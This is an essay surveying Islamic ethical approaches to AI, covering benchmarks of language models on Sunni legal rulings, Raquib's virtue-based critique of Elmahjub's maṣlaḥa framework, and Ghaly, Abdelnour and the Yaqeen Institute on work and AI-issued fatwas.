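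In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) asked six models to answer 120 questions, mostly about worship, from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. The models had to answer each question according to each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and in English, which makes 960 question-and-answer pairs. One question concerns funeral prayers for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shāfiʿī and Ḥanbalī schools prescribe them, and the Ḥanafī and Mālikī schools do not. A model that has learned mainly from Ḥanafī texts could therefore give a Shāfiʿī mourner a ruling that is correct for the Ḥanafī school but wrong for the mourner's own.

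The three best models gave these shares of fully correct answers in English:

| Model | Ḥanafī | Ḥanbalī | Shāfiʿī | Mālikī |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Fanar (Arabic and English) | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |

Elmahjub seems to be right about the Ḥanafī school and wrong, at least for the two larger models, about the Shāfiʿī. Atif and colleagues say that only GPT-4o shows the disparity, but their figures for Gemini follow the same order. They suspect the cause is that Ḥanafī material is the most plentiful online. Another possible cause is the answer key, because the team knew the Ḥanafī school best and corrected several of its entries. If that were the main cause, the gap should also appear in Arabic, since the English answers are translations of the Arabic ones. GPT-4o's scores in Arabic range only from 26 to 30 per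 cent, which makes the online material a likelier explanation.

GPT-4o averaged 46 per cent in English and 28 per cent in Arabic, as one would expect from Elmahjub's first obstacle. On *IslamTrust*, which tests Islamic values rather than law, the best model scored higher in Arabic (71.43 per cent) than in English (61.58 per cent). The shortage of Arabic data may therefore harm models' knowledge of detailed rulings more than their general sense of Islamic ethics, although the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

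Jurists have an old saying that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. For a tenth of the questions, Atif and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if they had any doubt. In English, GPT-4o never did, and got about 45 per cent wrong. In Arabic, Gemini declined to answer 90 per cent of the time and was wrong on only 1 per cent, which is safe but not very helpful.

The benchmark that Elmahjub helped build covers contracts, crime and family law as well as worship. Elmahjub and colleagues planted false assumptions in 51 extra questions. In one, they asked for the eight conditions that Abū Ḥanīfa set for a contract of advance purchase. He set six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted only four of the 51 false assumptions, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44.

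The models were better at explaining the law than at stating it. GPT-5 correctly answered 78 per cent of questions about the reason behind a ruling, but only 47 per cent of those that asked for an exact list of conditions. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the rule it is explaining. The published hallucination rates are a poor measure of how often models invent sources, because the scoring rules count any incorrect answer as a hallucination.

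Elmahjub and colleagues call their test pluralist, but the pluralism is mostly in the choice of books, and even that choice is uneven. About a quarter of the 38 books are Ḥanafī and only two are Ẓāhirī, partly because fewer texts from the smaller schools exist in digital form. Only five of the 718 items belong to the task of synthesising positions across schools. GPT-5 got one of the five right without worked examples and three with examples. Because the overall score is an average across 13 types of task, those five items count for as much as the 267 on whether a named book discusses a named concept. If GPT-5 had missed two more of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have taken first place. None of the 13 tasks requires a model to reason from *maṣlaḥa* about a new problem.

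Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests and may well score higher. The case for keeping a jurist in charge does not depend entirely on the scores, since many Muslim authorities hold that only a qualified person can issue a fatwa. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), which covers only Sunni Islam, likewise discourages companies from using its results to market AI as an authoritative Islamic adviser.

A jurist using a model as an assistant can check the conditions it lists for a contract and notice that two are false, which most lay users cannot do. But checking takes time, and Elmahjub's jurist in Cairo wanted the chatbot to save him time when comparing schools. Five questions are too few to tell whether he could rely on it for that.

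## Raquib's critique and other Islamic approaches to AI

Elmahjub's duty-based and welfare-based readings of *maṣlaḥa* both judge acts. A jurist using either one asks whether a hospital may reuse patient records or whether a car may swerve, and has little reason to ask about the engineers' character. Amana Raquib, who teaches at the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi, thinks an ethics of technology has to begin with people's character and their purposes in building things. In the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Features Dr. Amana Raquib on ‘Islam and Postmodern Technology’*, she says Western academics had already produced plenty of criticism of technology, and she wanted to do something constructive from an Islamic perspective.

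### Character and purpose

A year before Elmahjub's article on AI appeared, Raquib and three colleagues proposed a virtue-based Islamic ethics for AI. One of them, Junaid Qadir, later worked with Elmahjub on self-driving cars. The group took up the philosopher Shannon Vallor's list of twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control and humility, which she thinks people need to live well with new technology. Raquib and her colleagues approve of Vallor's turn to character but object that she says too little about human nature, or about the kind of society that virtuous people should build.

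Raquib and her colleagues fill this gap with the objectives of Islamic law. The objectives are what designers, officials and users should aim for, and the virtues make them able and willing to do it. Jurists rank goods by how badly people need them. Essentials come first, then needs, then enhancements, which make life easier or more pleasant. Raquib and her colleagues apply this ranking to software that diagnoses disease. Saving the patient's life is an essential, while a faster diagnosis is only an enhancement, so a hospital should not use the software for its speed if it endangers patients more than a human doctor would.

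The hospital ruling depends on comparing outcomes, although Raquib and her colleagues reject consequentialism. They argue that nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology, and that anyone who weighs those effects will bring their own bias. They make the comparison less carefully when they discuss courts. They would prohibit judges from using software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because a wrong score could ruin someone's life. The principle here is "blocking the means" (*sadd al-dharāʾiʿ*), which lets jurists forbid something normally allowed because it leads to harm. But judges also make mistakes without software, and by the standard used for the hospital, one would first have to ask whether the software makes more of them.

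Self-driving cars are a better example of what a focus on virtue adds. Elmahjub and Qadir ask what the car should do in a crash, whereas Raquib and her colleagues ask what people lose when they stop driving. They argue that driving requires responsibility and empathy, and that teaching people these qualities is as great a social good as preventing accidents. Someone who never learns to control his temper on the road may harm people elsewhere.

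This is a fair question, but "as great" needs a lot of support. Suppose self-driving cars would save a thousand lives a year in one country. Anyone who wants to keep human drivers for the sake of their character would have to show that driving improves it, and road rage is at least some evidence that it does not.

### Four points of dispute

Raquib's *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) appeared in the same issue of *Philosophy and Technology* as Elmahjub's article. In his reply, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub says she raises fundamental concerns about his concepts and methods. He groups them under four topics: the meaning of *maṣlaḥa*, the understanding of AI across disciplines, the representation of standard Islamic values, and the use of jurisprudence to assess technology. The reply's abstract lists these topics without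 giving the arguments, but their other writings show where the two scholars differ on each.

Raquib and her colleagues use *maṣlaḥa* to mean the human good, both individual and social, as defined by the objectives of the law. They put the community's good before the individual's and preventing harm before gaining benefit. They regard duty and consequences, the Western headings Elmahjub uses, as incomplete theories of ethics because neither gives enough weight to virtue.

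Elmahjub had already defended his vocabulary in 2021, arguing that it makes applied ethics clearer. His two headings make explicit the jurists' disagreement over sacrificing one life for many. This defence works well against the objection that Western terms have no place in the discussion, but less well against the objection that two headings are too few. Raquib's own rule about the community also needs to be clearer, since it does not settle whether the passengers on al-Ghazālī's boat count as a community.

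The second point concerns what AI is. Elmahjub's headings in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* include privacy and autonomy, which an engineer can work on in a particular system. But Raquib told the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab that nobody can judge one technology apart from the web of technologies it belongs to.

If a robot looked after an old man, a jurist using Elmahjub's headings would ask whether it records his conversations and whether he agreed to have it. Raquib and her colleagues would also ask why his society needs a machine to care for him. A welfare-based jurist could count some of what worries them, such as the man's loneliness. But if people gradually stop believing that children owe care to their parents, they will also stop counting the lack of that care as a harm, and the jurist will find nothing wrong. A duty fixed by revelation would not change with people's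 beliefs, so Elmahjub's duty-based reading can answer the objection better than his welfare-based one.

Elmahjub has the better case on the third point, the representation of Islamic values. Raquib and her colleagues say that Islam offers clearly defined principles and a strong consensus on what a good life is. They also concede that the scriptural sources do not give a single view, and that Raquib's list of what belongs under each objective is her own. In December 2021, Raquib and Qadir helped convene a conference in Lahore, where participants agreed on twelve points about AI, including that nobody should use it to promote injustice and that avoiding harm comes before potential benefit. Al-Ghazālī and al-Shāṭibī could both have accepted all twelve and still disagreed about the boat case. Raquib might answer that jurists seldom have to decide who drowns, and that Elmahjub makes Islamic ethics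 look more divided than it is by choosing such cases.

The last issue is whether jurisprudence is the right tool for judging technology. The cases Elmahjub takes from the jurists are about whether an act is permitted, such as attacking a human shield or torturing a suspect. That approach suits a regulator, who has to approve or refuse a system. But an engineer makes hundreds of smaller decisions that no jurist will see, such as which complaints to follow up and how long to keep testing, and these depend much more on character.

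Raquib and her colleagues do not want virtue to replace law, however. They say that virtues are too individual to guide policy without shared norms. Elmahjub, in turn, relied on character when he asked people to trust the doctors of dying patients, so the two sides are closer on this point than on the others.

### What makes work good

Mohammed Ghaly, of the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) in Doha, starts with work, a part of life that AI is changing, and asks what Muslim scholars have valued in it. In *What Makes Work “Good” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2023), he identifies three widely accepted ideas: work is good in itself, a Muslim's profession must be permissible in Islam, and workers should keep good relations with everyone involved. He considers what each idea means for work that involves AI. He doesn't claim that every scholar accepted all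 three, or that they cover all Islamic teaching about work.

For the first idea, he draws on theologians, philosophers and Sufis (Muslim mystics) as well as jurists. Theologians held that God guarantees every creature its provision but that people still have to seek it, as birds and ants do. Jurists made earning a living a duty for anyone able to work who has basic needs to meet or dependants to support. The philosopher Ibn Sīnā wanted rulers to give everyone in the city a role. The main objection came from some Sufis, who thought earning a living showed a lack of trust in God. Another Sufi, al-Muḥāsibī (d. 857), replied that trust belongs to the heart, so a person can work and trust God at the same time.

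If work is good in itself, a calculation of income will miss part of what people lose to automation. Suppose a warehouse replaces its workers with robots but pays the workers their old wages for life. They have still lost their work. They might replace it with unpaid work, since the philosophers Ghaly cites thought the return for work could be gratitude instead of pay. In that sense, a former packer who looks after a sick neighbour is still working.

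Ghaly concludes that nothing in the Islamic tradition is an insurmountable barrier to AI at work, as long as people take precautions to protect the moral values attached to it. He adds that Muslims can learn from their own history of automata, the self-operating machines that thrived in Islamic civilisation.

He also looks at what Gulf governments have written about AI ethics. Dubai's 2019 guidelines concentrate on universal principles and hardly draw on Islamic values. Qatar's 2019 strategy calls for an ethics based on the local context but gives almost no detail. Saudi Arabia's 2022 principles include a commitment to cultural values but little explanation of what difference these would make.

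This supports Elmahjub's complaint that the debate is mainly Western. But Muslim-majority states produced all three documents, so giving Muslims a larger part in setting standards doesn't guarantee that anyone will make an Islamic argument. Someone has to work out those arguments first, which is a better reason for Elmahjub's project than the number of Muslims affected.

### The heart and the scales

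Two more recent works give different answers to the question of what should decide whether a use of AI is acceptable. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, looks mainly at what it does to the user. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Yaqeen Institute, an American centre for Islamic research, set out a procedure for scholars. (*Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence.)

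Abdelnour is a theologian at al-Azhar University and the Oxford Centre for Muslim-Christian Studies. He points out that the Qurʾān attributes understanding to the heart (*qalb*), which in Islamic thought is the centre of moral judgement as well as feeling. He thinks Muslims have worried too much about whether AI can match the human mind and too little about the hearts of the people using it. In his view, users should consider what they will gain and lose before asking a chatbot to write something. They may save an hour but get out of the habit of thinking. Abdelnour considers this a religious loss too, because the Qurʾān treats reflection as a form of worship.

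He accepts that governments need to regulate AI and uses *maṣlaḥa* and blocking the means as tools, so he has some common ground with Elmahjub. But he expects regulation to achieve little unless people first reform themselves, which puts him closer to Raquib. He leaves how to reform a heart to later research.

Abdelnour also wavers over whether AI is neutral. He writes that tools have no moral value in themselves, but a few lines later he writes that the idea of value-neutral AI is no longer tenable. This matters for his approach because good intentions will not help a user whose face-recognition software works badly on dark skin. Abdelnour does not cite Elmahjub, although he recommends "pluralist ethical frameworks" as one starting point for design.

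AbuTaleb and colleagues begin with fixed prohibitions. If Islamic law clearly forbids something, no benefit can justify it. For everything else, scholars use *fiqh al-muwāzanāt*, the jurisprudence of balancing. Sometimes they have to choose between two benefits, as when a school can afford either a tutoring system or a tool for preserving Arabic. Sometimes they must choose the lesser of two harms. Most often they must judge a technology that does both good and harm. The model for this is the Qurʾān's verse on wine and gambling, which states that both have some benefit but that the sin in them is greater.

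Scholars must meet five conditions before they can weigh anything properly:

- They need to know the objectives and maxims of the law.
- They have to check that the technology really belongs in the legal category they want to use.
- They must understand how it works in practice.
- They must consider where it will lead in the long run.
- They have to decide which problems deserve attention first.

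This approach is close to Elmahjub's hybrid. He left open which moral problems call for duty, and AbuTaleb and colleagues answer that duty applies where there is a clear prohibition. That works for a gambling app, but the texts do not mention most uses of AI, so nearly everything is decided by weighing benefits against harms.

AbuTaleb and colleagues rely heavily on the maxim that "preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits". They apply it to a teaching system that would improve children's results but might expose them to harmful content, and conclude that preventing the harm has priority. Without some view of how likely or serious the exposure has to be, the same reasoning would justify closing a school library, since its books might also expose children to harmful content.

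They are more specific than Elmahjub about who should be liable when something goes wrong. Classical Islamic law holds a person who directly causes harm liable even if the act was permissible. Someone who causes harm indirectly is liable only if the act was impermissible and clearly led to the harm. A machine cannot be held liable on either ground, so a human being must be.

If a driverless car swerves into a bystander and the manufacturer counts as the direct cause, it has to pay regardless of how it programmed the car. If it counts as an indirect cause, it pays only if the program was impermissible, and to decide that, the court must again choose between al-Ghazālī and al-Shāṭibī.

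### Asking a chatbot for a ruling

AbuTaleb and colleagues test their method on fatwas written by AI. They say there are too few scholars for the world's 1.9 billion Muslims, and that many who live as minorities would have no guidance at all without AI. A model can also adapt its answer to a person's school of law and circumstances. But they fear that AI could misapply the law in ways that sound plausible, drift towards the secular assumptions in its mostly English training data, and weaken ties between scholars and the people who consult them. They conclude that AI may pass on settled knowledge and help scholars search texts, but must not issue fatwas or apply general rules to someone's personal situation.

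Dubai's government has run an AI fatwa service since 2019. According to Ghaly, its pilot version was designed to answer around 200 questions about prayer. If it only repeats settled answers, it would probably be acceptable.

A harder case would be a convert in a town without a mosque who takes medication twice a day and asks a chatbot whether she has to fast during Ramadan. Under the Yaqeen guidelines, the chatbot may tell her that Islam exempts the sick, but it may not tell her whether her own illness counts and should send her to a scholar. Abdelnour would want her to ask herself whether she has begun to treat the chatbot as an authority on God's will. Elmahjub would probably accept both pieces of advice.

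But she has no scholar nearby. AbuTaleb and colleagues respond by ranking the two goods at stake. They argue that sound guidance protects religion, which is an essential, while easier access to guidance is only an improvement. This omits needs, the middle rank that jurists recognise, and guidance for someone who would otherwise have none could well belong there. They also present personal answers as AI's advantage over older online fatwa collections, but then prohibit AI from giving such answers. Their best defence is that other solutions exist, since a scholar could answer her by phone.

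AbuTaleb and colleagues' argument from accountability is stronger than their ranking. Critics say that teachers "program" scholars much as companies train models. AbuTaleb and colleagues reply that even if this is true, a scholar can explain how he reached a ruling and has to answer for it before God and the community. The argument would still hold if models stopped making mistakes. A non-Muslim can assess most of it, which makes it the kind of public reason Elmahjub was looking for in 2021. Abdelnour's argument that a machine has no heart is much harder to put in terms a non-Muslim can assess.

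Accountability supports a narrower rule than the guidelines' requirement that all the reasoning come from human scholars. If a scholar checks a model's reasoning, accepts it and signs the fatwa, a person is accountable for the result, but the guidelines would still forbid this.

Unlike Abdelnour, AbuTaleb and colleagues cite Elmahjub's 2023 article, in a footnote to a sentence about "pluralist benchmarking". By this they mean keeping Islamic beliefs about truth while using legal tools such as analogy to decide when AI's answers serve the purposes of the law. Elmahjub meant his proposal for a debate between moral traditions, but in the Yaqeen framework it becomes a method for Muslims to use among themselves.

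Their plans for infrastructure reflect the same priority. They want Muslim-majority countries to build their own computing centres and models, with training data that respect "orthodox Islamic commitments". Selecting data for orthodoxy could add to Elmahjub's worry about minority views. Separate models would give Muslims more control over their own tools, but would not settle which standards should apply to systems they share with everyone else.
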